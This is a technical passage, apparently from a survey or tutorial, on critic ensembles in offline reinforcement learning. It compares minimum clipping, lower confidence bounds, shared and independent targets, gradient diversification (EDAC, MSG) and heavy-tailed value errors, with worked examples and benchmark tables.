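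With two critics, taking the lower estimate is called clipped double Q-learning. In the example, the seen action now scores 7.5 and the unseen action 4, so the actor prefers the seen one.

The lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the mean:

$$Q_{\text{LCB}}(s,a) = \bar{Q}(s,a) - \beta\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimates, computed with the number of critics as the divisor. With $\beta = 1$ the unseen action scores about 4.9 and the seen one about 7.7. Any $\beta$ above about 0.28 is enough to reverse the mean's preference in this example.

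*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (REDQ; Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a milder rule, taking the minimum over $M$ of the $N$ critics, drawn at random at each update. Over the ten possible pairs from the five critics above, the minimum averages 6.1 for the unseen action and 7.7 for the seen one. A single draw is less reliable than this average, because three of the ten pairs still give the unseen action the higher minimum.

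All these rules assume that critics disagree more where their estimates are worse, which a practitioner has to check separately.

### In the target, in the actor, or in both

A penalty in the critic target lowers the values the critics learn, while a penalty in the actor objective changes only which actions the actor prefers. All the critics can train towards one shared target, or each can train towards an independent target based on its own estimate. Four methods show the main combinations of penalty placement and target type.

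| Method | Critic target | Actor objective |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Minimum of 2, shared | Minimum of 2 |
| REDQ | Minimum of a random 2 out of 10, shared | Mean of all 10 |
| SAC-N | Minimum of all $N$, shared | Minimum of all $N$ |
| MSG | Each critic's own estimate, without a penalty | Mean minus $\beta$ standard deviations |

Where the penalty is applied matters because a penalty in the target compounds as an overestimate does. Suppose the critics' standard deviation is 0.1 at every next action and the target subtracts $\beta$ standard deviations. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 1$, the estimates settle $0.099/(1-0.99) = 9.9$ points lower than without the penalty. At $\beta = 4$, they settle 39.6 points lower. A penalty in the actor objective is subtracted only once, though the disagreement itself can accumulate from step to step if the critics have independent targets.

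If the penalty were only in the target, the actor in the five-critic example would still follow the critics' mean to the unseen action. The target would give that action a lower value when it came up as the next action $a'$, but the penalty would not directly steer the actor away from it.

REDQ leaves this gap because Chen and colleagues designed it for online learning, where the agent can test the action. They wanted it to learn from few environment steps, so they used a high update-to-data ratio of 20 updates per step, compared with 1 in SAC. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that so many updates also increase overestimation. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Chen and colleagues compared REDQ with SAC at the same high ratio and with an ensemble that used the plain mean in its target. REDQ learned fastest. It underestimated values slightly,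 and by nearly the same amount across the state-action pairs that the policy visited. An error that is equal for all actions does not affect the choice between them, so how uniform an error is can matter as much as its size.

Their analysis shows why REDQ has two settings, $N$ and $M$. It covers a finite set of actions and assumes that the critics' errors are independent, average to zero and follow the same distribution for every critic. Under these conditions:

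- The expected bias that one update adds depends on $M$ and does not depend on $N$.
- With $M = 1$ the bias is zero or positive.
- Raising $M$ never increases the bias, and if the errors have an upper limit, a large enough $M$ makes it negative.

Increasing the number of critics $N$ makes the ensemble's average more stable. It doesn't make the target more pessimistic unless the target uses the minimum of the whole ensemble.

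On a fixed dataset, taking the minimum of a random pair of critics is a weak safeguard against overestimation. *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Boney and colleagues, 2022) uses REDQ's target and its mean-based actor in both the offline and online phases, but relies on an added behaviour-cloning term to keep the actor near the data. This term penalises the squared distance between the actor's action and the recorded one.

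### How large a penalty the minimum applies

Minimum clipping has no explicit multiplier, but the number of critics acts as one. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, treat the critics' estimates as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They use an existing approximation for the expected lowest of $N$ draws:

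$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{i} Q_i\Big] \approx m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right)\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The formula gives these penalties:

| Critics | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in standard deviations | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

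Going from 10 critics to 500 roughly doubles the penalty.

With two critics, the minimum and the lower confidence bound coincide. The mean lies halfway between the two estimates, so each is half their distance away from it:

$$\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}|Q_1 - Q_2|, \qquad \min(Q_1, Q_2) = \bar{Q} - \sigma.$$

The minimum is therefore exactly one standard deviation below the mean, if the standard deviation is measured on those two estimates. The table lists a penalty of only 0.6 for two critics because it uses the underlying standard deviation, the spread one would find by training a very large number of critics. Two random draws often land close together, and for Gaussian estimates half their distance averages exactly $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, of that underlying spread. The penalty in clipped double Q-learning is therefore mild on average but erratic, since two critics that happen to agree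 on a wrong value incur none.

The lower confidence bound lets the user set the strength of the penalty directly. Ghasemipour and colleagues used multipliers of 4 and 8 in most of their experiments with MSG. By the formula above, the minimum would need about 19,000 critics to subtract 4 standard deviations. Multipliers this large can also put the bound below every critic's estimate. The lowest of $N$ estimates is never more than $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations below their mean, which is 1.7 for four critics, so with a multiplier of 4 the actor trains on a value below all four estimates whenever the critics disagree.

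### SAC-N: minimum clipping as the only safeguard

Earlier offline methods often used the minimum of two critics alongside some other restraint, so it was unclear what the minimum contributed. An and colleagues tested it alone. Their SAC-N is SAC with the number of critics raised from 2 to $N$. All the critics train towards

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s'),$$

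and the actor maximises the same minimum for actions in the current state. The logarithm is SAC's usual bonus for keeping the policy random, and $\alpha$ is its weight. The method has no cloning term and no explicit penalty on unseen actions.

These are normalised scores from their experiments, averaged over four random seeds. The CQL column comes from their own runs of that method.

| Dataset | SAC | CQL | SAC-N | Critics in SAC-N |
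|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 10 |
| hopper-medium | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 500 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 7.4 | 86.3 | 101.8 | 200 |
| walker2d-medium | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 20 |
| walker2d-expert | 0.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 | 100 |
| pen-human | 4.3 | 35.2 | 9.5 | 100 |

Across all 18 locomotion datasets, the average scores were 84.5 for SAC-N, 73.7 for CQL and 16.2 for SAC. With ten critics on halfcheetah-medium, the penalty (the gap between the critics' mean and minimum estimates) was much larger for uniformly random actions than for actions from the policy that collected the data, as intended. Adding critics widened that difference. On the medium datasets, SAC-N chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did, so its penalty still allowed some departures from the data.

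The required number of critics varied widely. In Kumar and colleagues' earlier test on hopper-medium, value estimates still exploded with twenty critics, consistent with SAC-N needing hundreds on Hopper. Training time grew much more slowly than the number of critics because a graphics processor evaluates small critics in parallel. A thousand updates took 21 seconds with two critics and 44 with 500, while memory use rose from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes.

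An and colleagues traced the demand for critics to the slopes of their estimates. Near a recorded action $a$ on which all the critics agree, their disagreement about a small step of length $k$ in direction $w$ is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(Q_j(s, a + k w)\big) \approx k^2\, w^{\top}\operatorname{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\,w.$$

If the critics' gradients point almost the same way, the critics keep agreeing in some direction as the action moves away from the data, and taking their minimum applies almost no penalty there. Ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC) adds a loss that discourages similarity between the gradients. On hopper-medium, 50 critics scored 7.3 without this loss and 101.6 with it. The loss can also reduce performance, as on hopper-random, where the score fell from 25.3 to 6.7 at the same setting.

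SAC-N failed on pen-human, which has only 5,000 transitions. Its Hopper result also looks fragile. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) compiles published benchmark scores in which SAC-N reaches only 40.8 on hopper-medium, compared with 101.7 for EDAC. A larger ensemble doesn't help every method, either. When An and colleagues raised the number of critics in CQL from 2 to 100, its score on hopper-medium fell from 61.9 to 43.7. CQL already lowers its value estimates, and taking the minimum over more critics lowers them further.

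### Shared and independent targets

In SAC-N and REDQ, the critics train towards one pessimistic number. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that this can defeat its own purpose, and they analyse the problem with the theory of infinitely wide networks used above for random starting weights. Let $X$ be the recorded state-action pairs, $R$ their rewards, and $X'$ the pairs that follow, each consisting of a next state and the action that a fixed policy takes there. With the generalisation weights from that theory collected in a matrix $C$, a critic $i$ that fits the targets $y_i$ gives the next pairs the estimates

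$$Q_i(X') = C\,y_i + \Delta_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the leftover of the critic's random starting function, which averages to zero over the critics.

With independent targets, $y_i = R + \gamma Q_i(X')$. Each critic feeds its own leftover back into its next target, and after many rounds

$$Q_i(X') = S\,(C R + \Delta_i), \qquad S = I + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots$$

The matrix $S$ carries rewards and errors back along the chain of predictions. Taking the lower confidence bound with $\beta = 1$ at the end gives

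$$Q_{\text{LCB}}^{\text{independent}} = S C R - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(S\,\Delta_i)^2\big]},$$

with squares and roots taken entry by entry.

With shared targets, every critic receives the same $y = R + \gamma Q_{\text{LCB}}(X')$. The critics then differ only by $\Delta_i$, so their spread is the same after every round, and the errors further down the path never add to it. The target subtracts this spread before $S$ acts:

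$$Q_{\text{LCB}}^{\text{shared}} = S C R - S\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_i^2\big]}.$$

Both results hold when $\gamma\lVert C\rVert < 1$, which keeps the repeated backups from diverging. The penalty with independent targets is a square root, so it cannot be negative. The penalty with shared targets is a weighted sum of spreads, and some weights in $S$ can be negative because raising a network's estimate for one pair may lower its estimate for another. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the penalty is negative, and subtracting it gives a bonus.

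Suppose an estimate depends on two uncertain pairs whose leftovers are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Weights in $S$ | Penalty, independent targets | Penalty, shared targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| 1 and −1.5 | 1.80 | −0.50 |

With weights of 1 and −1.5, shared targets raise the estimate by half a point exactly where independent targets would lower it most. When no weight is negative, shared targets always penalise at least as much as independent ones, and often more. Shared targets can therefore penalise too much in one place and too little in another.

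Subtracting a penalty inside each backup is not a mistake in itself. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimistic value iteration, a method from the theoretical literature that does so:

$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big] - b_h(s,a).$$

Here $h$ counts the steps, $V_{h+1}$ is the estimated value of the next state, and the penalty $b_h$ is large where data are scarce. When the average over next states uses ordinary probabilities, which are never negative, a penalty at a later step can only lower the estimates for earlier steps. With a neural critic, a later penalty might raise some of those estimates.

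Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems to test whether the bonus can arise in actual runs. Each problem had linear critics, 30-dimensional states and actions, a discount of 0.5 and only 25 transitions. They discarded the runs in which $\gamma\lVert C\rVert$ was 1 or more. In 221 runs, shared targets gave a bonus for at least one state-action pair. The problems were artificial, with random rewards and next states that did not depend on the action, so the count shows that the failure is easy to construct but is weak evidence of how often it occurs on a real dataset.

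In a second toy problem, shared targets seemed to work. The agent moves along a line towards a reward, and the data omit the middle stretch. A good ensemble should disagree about states from which the policy will enter the gap and agree about states beyond it. Sixty-four critics with independent targets showed this pattern, and the shared minimum and shared lower confidence bound came close to the lower edge of their estimates. The experiment also showed a limit of the theorem, which assumes infinitely wide networks. As the networks grew wider, their disagreement nearly vanished, and ordinary finite networks behaved better than the formula predicts.

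### The benchmark evidence against shared targets

MSG follows from this analysis. Switching it to shared targets takes two lines of code, so Ghasemipour and colleagues could compare the designs directly.

| D4RL tasks | Critics | Shared lower confidence bound | Shared minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 4 | Well below MSG, and below a single critic | On a par with MSG |
| Locomotion | 64 | | Large drop on 7 of 12 datasets |
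| AntMaze | 4 and 64 | Failed | Failed |

MSG itself performed well on both groups of tasks at both sizes. Differences this large are hard to explain by chance, even though the shared-target runs on AntMaze used only two random seeds per setting.

The comparison gives only limited evidence about why the shared lower confidence bound failed, for two reasons. The shared bound used the same multipliers as MSG, 4 and 8, but applied them inside the target, where they compound over the whole path to the goal. Excessive pessimism could therefore explain the failure as well as a hidden bonus could. CQL also failed on AntMaze in these experiments, although the CQL paper had reported 61.2 on antmaze-medium-play, and Ghasemipour and colleagues could not reproduce that figure with the public code either. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from the training set-up.

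SAC-N did succeed with a shared minimum on the same three locomotion robots, but An and colleagues chose the ensemble size for each robot, from 10 critics on HalfCheetah to as many as 500 on Hopper. A fixed ensemble of 64 subtracts about 2.3 standard deviations on every robot, more than SAC-N needed on HalfCheetah and less than it used on Hopper. With shared minimum clipping, the number of critics controls the pessimism and needs tuning, whereas in MSG one can add critics without changing $\beta$.

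Independent targets have also worked with diffusion policies, a newer kind of policy that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combines the two and, as in MSG, uses the lower confidence bound only to guide the policy. The method did much better on AntMaze than earlier diffusion policies, but it also rewards varied actions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the independent targets.

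### Shared targets in the methods of 2026

Despite this evidence, several methods from 2026 use shared targets, and some of them do well in mazes. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026), or QAM, uses ten critics with a pessimistic target. It trains a flow policy, a generative model that turns random noise into an action over several small steps. *QPILOTS* (2026) also trains its critics towards a pessimistic ensemble target, with the next action drawn from the policy after the critic has adjusted it. In *GEM* (2026), all the critics fit $r + \gamma V(s')$, and the method judges an action by their lowest estimate.

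*Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) uses a small penalty for disagreement. Its ten critics share a lower-confidence-bound target, which is their mean minus a multiple of their spread. The coefficient is 0.5 for AntMaze, cubes, puzzles and the drawer scene in OGBench, and 0 for the humanoid mazes, which leaves the plain mean. Under the usual definition, a coefficient of 0.5 subtracts half a standard deviation, while taking the minimum of ten critics subtracts about 1.6. The formula as printed would subtract only 0.16 standard deviations, because it divides the square root of the summed squared deviations by the number of critics.

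*Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared several flow-policy methods on 50 OGBench tasks with eight seeds. QAM succeeded in 62% of attempts on antmaze-large and 29% on antmaze-giant. A later version that limits how far the policy can move from its starting point reached 89% and 41%. These results show that a method with a shared pessimistic target can succeed in a maze.

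Three differences may reconcile the newer methods' results with the earlier failures. The newer methods can use a much weaker penalty, which leaves less to compound. They also start from a policy that imitates the data and fine-tune it under some restraint, so the critics are less likely to extrapolate badly on the next action in the target. In MSG, by contrast, the ensemble was meant to supply most of the pessimism. Finally, OGBench uses different mazes and data from D4RL. The theorem is compatible with all of this because it proves only that a bonus can occur. A decisive test would change the targets in one of the newer methods while keeping its policy, data and penalty strength the same.

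When the ensemble is the main safeguard, the evidence favours independent targets with a penalty in the actor objective. A shared target is easier to justify when another mechanism already keeps the policy near the data. In that case, a coefficient of 0.5 or less is a better starting point than MSG's 4 or 8. Once the agent starts acting, strong minimum clipping can also discourage the exploration needed for online learning.

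A second critic can still matter in these settings. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two strong methods, the flow-based FQL and the behaviour-regularised ReBRAC, performed worse on antmaze-large and the drawer scene without their second critic. The paper's own method uses a single critic. It replaces the search for the highest-rated next action with a set of constraints, so its updates never select an overestimate through that search.

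Other variants change what the penalty acts on. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the lower confidence bound to choose the action at which the target evaluates the critic. Starting from the actor's action $\mu$, they take a short step in the direction that raises the bound fastest:

$$\mu_p = \mu + \sqrt{2\delta}\;\frac{\nabla_a Q_{\text{LCB}}(s,a)}{\lVert\nabla_a Q_{\text{LCB}}(s,a)\rVert}\bigg|_{a=\mu}.$$

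The limit $\delta$ on the size of the step shrinks to zero during training. The method uses two critics and $\beta = 1$, so the bound is the minimum of the two estimates. The step can lead to an action with a higher estimate, less disagreement between the critics, or both, but the new action is not necessarily closer to the data. The method improved two existing offline algorithms on D4RL.

Upadhyay's UNIQ applies its penalty to state values. It extends IQL with an ensemble of state-value networks and computes the critic target from their mean minus $\kappa$ standard deviations. In single-seed tests, $\kappa = 1$ scored 77.4 on walker2d-medium and 13.7 on hopper-medium-replay, compared with 82.5 and 58.1 without a penalty. Upadhyay concludes that no single value of $\kappa$ suits every task and chooses it per dataset, but this averaged only 59.4 over four datasets, compared with 57.7 without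 a penalty. A large penalty clearly hurt performance in these runs, but the gain from a small one is no larger than a change of seed could produce.

Dong and colleagues instead penalise the critic without measuring disagreement. They add to its loss a term like CQL's,

$$c\,\big(Q(s,a_\pi) - Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\big),$$

where $a_\pi$ is the action the policy has just generated. MSG's optional CQL-style penalty has the same form, and Ghasemipour and colleagues found it useful when the data are narrow, because critics that have seen only good actions have little basis for rating bad ones. In the 2026 comparison, the method with this penalty raised success on the four-cube task from the best competitor's 19% to 54%, and on antmaze-giant from 41% to 62%. It did worse than the best competitor on the two-cube task, with 58% compared with 81%, and on the larger button puzzle, with 85% compared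 with 99%. A penalty that ignores disagreement lowers the policy's own actions even where the critics have good evidence for them.

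## Checking whether disagreement tracks error

Every penalty described so far relies on critics agreeing where their estimates are right and disagreeing where they may be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that critics should give similar values where data are rich and diverse values where data are scarce. For the penalty to work as intended, missing data must raise disagreement, and disagreement must be largest where the critics' error is largest. An agent's score doesn't directly test either condition, because a penalty can also improve the score just by making the actor more cautious.

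### What makes estimates spread

The penalty should respond to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data or knowledge, but random outcomes and unfinished optimisation can also make the critics' estimates differ.

If an action gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability, its value is 10, and critics with plenty of data should all estimate about 10 despite the randomness. In practice, each critic keeps adjusting to its latest minibatch, so noisy rewards can keep the critics in disagreement even about a well-covered action. Chenreddy and Delage (2026) object in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ensembles often conflate this randomness with missing knowledge.

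Distributional critics, which predict a range of possible returns instead of only the average, make the two easier to separate. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes the calculation. Each critic predicts the same set of quantiles of the return. The variance of each quantile across critics, averaged over the quantiles, measures epistemic uncertainty. To measure outcome randomness, one averages the critics' quantiles first and then takes the variance of the resulting distribution. Here are two actions with an average estimate of 10:

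| Action | Critic 1 predicts | Critic 2 predicts | Epistemic variance | Outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, random outcome | 0 or 20 | 0 or 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Poorly known | 5 every time | 15 every time | 25 | 0 |

Ordinary critics would also get this idealised case right, since their estimates would be 10 and 10 for the first action and 5 and 15 for the second. Distributional critics also measure how random the outcomes are, so an experimenter can check whether high disagreement merely coincides with noisy outcomes.

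Unfinished optimisation matters most early in training, when no critic has fitted the data yet. In *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025), disagreement started high and generally fell during training, especially relative to the value estimates, which grew. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 18 simulated control tasks with ten training runs each. On tasks where a run's two critics disagreed more early in training, the final critics also differed more between runs ($R^2 = 0.77$). Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of how much training varies between runs. But if all ten runs settled on the same wrong value, the measured difference between runs would be zero.

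### Evidence that missing data raises disagreement

The standard supporting evidence comes from the experiment by An and colleagues described earlier. On halfcheetah-medium, minimum clipping with ten critics penalised random actions more than actions from the policy that collected the data. The critics' estimates also had a larger standard deviation for the random actions throughout training, and the size of the penalty closely followed this standard deviation, as the Gaussian approximation predicts.

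This measurement shows that disagreement can separate familiar actions from arbitrary ones, but it includes no comparison with realised returns. Random actions are also an easy test. Training moves the actor towards actions with a high estimate and low disagreement, so it tends to find the bad actions on which the critics happen to agree. HalfCheetah also needed the fewest critics of the three robots, so it may be the most favourable case.

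Hou and colleagues ran a more controlled test with their safety-cost critics. For 15 fixed policies, they deleted one region of the training data, retrained the ensemble, and checked on separate episodes whether disagreement was higher in that region. For comparison, they trained control ensembles with the same amount of data removed, but without targeting that region. They measured the result by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random state-action pair from the missing region has higher disagreement than a random pair from elsewhere, so guessing would give 0.5.

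In the two comparisons that Hou and colleagues report, the targeted deletion raised the AUC by 0.168 and 0.099. Compared with controls that had noise added to their targets, the gains were 0.126 and 0.110. Missing coverage therefore raises disagreement, but the effect is modest. A gain of 0.168 means that disagreement ranks about 17 more pairs in every hundred correctly. Hou and colleagues also caution that agreement can come from a shared bias, and that disagreement can come from harmless instability.

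### Agreement on a wrong value

Suppose five critics estimate the value of a bad action at 11, 11.2, 10.9, 11.1 and 10.8, while its true value is 3. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is only 0.14. Minimum clipping lowers the estimate to 10.8, and a lower confidence bound with $\beta = 8$, the stronger of MSG's usual multipliers, lowers it to about 9.9.

A larger multiplier $\beta$ may not help. In the earlier five-critic example, the seen action has a mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The bad action has a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation, so raising $\beta$ widens its lead.

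*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses the same problem for ensembles of judges that score responses. Its model, applied to critics, gives critic $j$ the error $c + u_j$, where all critics share $c$ and each has its own independent $u_j$. If these errors average to zero and have standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_u$, then for $N$ critics

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{error of the mean})^2\big] = \sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{N}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\text{disagreement}^2\big] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)\sigma_u^2 .$$

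The shared error appears only in the first expression. With five critics, $\sigma_c = 3$ and $\sigma_u = 0.5$, the typical error is 3.0 and the typical disagreement is 0.4. With $\sigma_c = 0$ and $\sigma_u = 3$, the typical error is 1.3 and the typical disagreement is 2.7. Disagreement is six times as large in the second case, even though the error is less than half as large. The paper concludes that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores and their disagreement without an external reference or further assumptions. For critics, the natural reference is the return the agent earns.

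Ensemble members trained from different random starts can still agree when they are wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained graph networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and that they kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and their errors grew. On those inputs, the ensemble improved the likelihood score by less than 3%. Critics have a different architecture, so the result shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is in reinforcement learning.

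A minimum level of uncertainty partly addresses errors that the critics share. *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that disagreement measures only how the critics' errors differ. Its online method ranks candidate next actions with two critics and narrows the list only when the gap in scores exceeds an uncertainty margin. A fixed floor keeps this margin above zero when the critics agree. In a controlled simulation, the floor was large enough to cover noise common to both critics. The floor makes the method slower to narrow the list, but it cannot identify the action on which the critics share an error because it is the same for every action.

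### Aligned gradients and the 500 critics

Critics can also agree wrongly because their estimates slope the same way. Let $g_j = \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)$ be the gradient of critic $j$ at a recorded action $a$. For a small step of length $k$ in the direction of a unit vector $w$, a first-order expansion gives

$$Q_j(s, a + k w) \approx Q_j(s,a) + k\, w^{\top} g_j .$$

If all critics agree at $a$, the first term is the same for each of them. The variance between critics then comes only from the second term and equals $k^2\, w^{\top}\operatorname{Var}(g_j)\,w$, the expression given earlier for SAC-N.

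Suppose two critics both rate a recorded two-dimensional action at 10, and their gradients have length 1 and point 20 degrees to either side of a common direction. A step of 0.5 in that common direction raises both estimates to 10.47, so minimum clipping subtracts nothing. A step of 0.5 at right angles gives estimates of 10.17 and 9.83, so clipping lowers the value to 9.83. The penalty is therefore zero in the direction that raises both estimates equally, which is also the direction in which training pushes the actor.

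An and colleagues prove a general version for gradients scaled to length 1. The variance of the gradients, summed over all $d$ action dimensions, equals $1 - \lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. If the least similar pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of $1 - \epsilon$, this total is at most $\frac{N-1}{N}\epsilon$. The direction with the least variance, $w_{\min}$, can have no more than an equal share of it:

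$$\operatorname{Var}\big(Q_j(s, a + k w_{\min})\big) \le \frac{1}{d}\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,k^2\,\epsilon .$$

The proof assumes that the critics agree exactly on the recorded action and are linear near it, so it applies to actions close to the data.

Even when their gradients are not aligned, the critics in a very small ensemble do not disagree, to first order, in some action directions. This is because the differences between $N$ gradients span at most $N - 1$ directions. Walker2d has six-dimensional actions, so two critics leave at least five independent directions without first-order disagreement. The number of dimensions cannot explain the trouble with Hopper, though, because its actions have only three.

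On hopper-medium, An and colleagues varied the number of critics and measured the cosine similarity of the least similar pair of gradients. The policy performed much worse when even that pair was closely aligned. This could explain the use of 500 critics. Under minimum clipping, one critic whose estimate falls in a given direction is enough to lower the value there, and a very large ensemble is more likely to contain such a critic. However, the evidence is a correlation, and the lowest similarity among the pairs tends to fall as critics are added, regardless of why performance improves.

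EDAC tries to create that variety directly. It adds to the critics' loss the term

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq j} \langle g_i, g_j\rangle,$$

averaged over recorded state-action pairs, where $\eta$ sets its weight and the $g_i$ have length 1. Minimising the term shrinks the average gradient and so increases the total variance. With no more than 50 critics on Hopper, EDAC averaged 85.2 over the 18 locomotion datasets, slightly above SAC-N's 84.5. On hopper-medium, its updates took about 30% less time than with SAC-N's 500 critics and about a third of the memory.

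EDAC's gain over SAC-N was largest on the small pen-human dataset, where the score rose from 9.5 to 52.1. Both methods stayed near zero on the hammer and relocate tasks. EDAC did somewhat worse than SAC-N on random Hopper and Walker2d data, where scores varied widely between seeds.

The loss can reach its minimum while the critics still agree completely in one direction. An and colleagues would have preferred to raise the variance in the direction where it was smallest, but this took too much computation, so they raised the total variance. Four critics with gradients $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ have the largest possible total variance but agree completely in the second dimension. The loss is the same for gradients of $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which have the same total variance but vary in every direction.

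The loss also discourages critics from agreeing when they are right. Where the data establish that the value rises in some direction, accurate critics should share that slope, but a large $\eta$ forces some of them away from it.

### Expert data without bad actions

Critics can learn that an action is bad only if something in the data suggests it. Suppose every action in an expert dataset is worth between 90 and 100. The critics may all extrapolate to about 95 for an unseen action that is really worth 20, because nothing in their training data shows how far the value can fall.

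For data this narrow, Ghasemipour and colleagues added the CQL-style term described earlier, with weight $\alpha$, to MSG. They also found it necessary on Hopper and Walker2d, where the dynamics can be chaotic and a small departure from the data can badly hurt performance. For a new dataset, they suggest starting with a $\beta$ of 4 or 8, searching for a suitable $\alpha$, and only then testing whether a smaller $\beta$ does better.

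Collecting more data from the same source does not fix the problem. Chenreddy and Delage give the example of a machine that wears out. If a cautious operator always replaces such machines early, the log has no data on what happens when they run longer, no matter how many machines it covers.

An and colleagues' results complicate the case for adding a conservative term. SAC-N scored between 105 and 110 on the three expert locomotion datasets using only minimum clipping to limit overestimation. On Walker2d, it needed five times as many critics for expert data as for medium data, so the stronger penalty from a larger ensemble may have replaced the conservative term. The locomotion datasets hold a million transitions each, but on the far smaller pen-human dataset SAC-N scored well below behavioural cloning, which reached 25.8.

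### Errors with heavy tails

Treating the minimum as a fixed number of standard deviations assumes a Gaussian distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. In *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Q-Value Bias in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the critics' actual errors on state-action pairs that agents encountered during online fine-tuning. They subtracted a Monte Carlo return, the discounted sum of rewards from real rollouts, from the critic's estimate. They measured the tails of these errors by kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when extreme values are more common.

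The table shows the errors of four offline-to-online methods on walker2d-medium after 100,000 online steps. Cal-QL adapts CQL for fine-tuning, PEX adds a new policy to the pretrained one, ENOTO uses a critic ensemble, and SO2 updates its critics more often.

| Method | Mean error | Standard deviation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 55 | 109 | 8.5 |
| PEX | 79 | 146 | 8.5 |
| ENOTO | 6 | 123 | 9.0 |
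| SO2 | 22 | 126 | 9.0 |

ENOTO's mean error is close to zero, but some of its estimates are hundreds of points too high. A mean near zero can therefore make an ensemble look well calibrated when it isn't. On hopper-medium-expert, errors tended to grow with distance from the offline data, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.44 for two measures of distance.

The finding is compatible with the Gaussian approximation for a single action, because Guo and colleagues pooled errors over many state-action pairs, whereas the approximation concerns several critics' estimates for one pair. Suppose the errors are normal for every pair, with a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of pairs and 3 for the other 10%. The pooled kurtosis is then 8.3, about what they measured. A lower confidence bound could correct for such errors if disagreement were also three times as large on the difficult pairs. Otherwise,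 a multiplier that suits the typical pair barely reduces the worst overestimates.

Their method, LAROO, limits how strongly extreme errors affect training. It replaces the squared TD error with

$$D_b(x) = \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{|x|}{b}\Big) + \frac{|x|}{b} - 1,$$

where $x$ is the TD error and the scale $b$ comes from the spread of TD errors in the current batch. Near zero the function behaves like $x^2/(2b^2)$, and for large errors it grows in a straight line. With $b = 10$, an error of 100 has about 10 times the gradient of an error of 1, where a squared loss would give it 100 times. LAROO also uses REDQ's minimum over a random subset of critics to bring the average error down.

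Guo and colleagues report that their method, LAROO, improved scores by a total of 550.4 points across 15 locomotion datasets within 100,000 online steps. BOORL, the Bayesian method of Hu and colleagues, improved them by 355.4 points from the same pretrained agents. About a third of LAROO's lead comes from walker2d-random, where it reached 71.6 and BOORL reached 6.4. In ablations, the ensemble without the new loss centred the errors but left heavy tails, while the new loss without the ensemble lightened the tails but left overestimation. Under the full method, errors on walker2d-medium-expert still had a kurtosis of 7.25 and a standard deviation of 71, so the new loss seems to limit the damage from extreme errors more than it removes them.

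### Calibrating or replacing the spread

A disagreement of 0.5 may be large in one task and small in another. Upadhyay's UNIQ rescales it with conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to find a threshold with a known rate of coverage. UNIQ sets aside a fifth of the dataset and computes the size of the TD error on each held-out transition, using the average $\bar V$ of its value networks:

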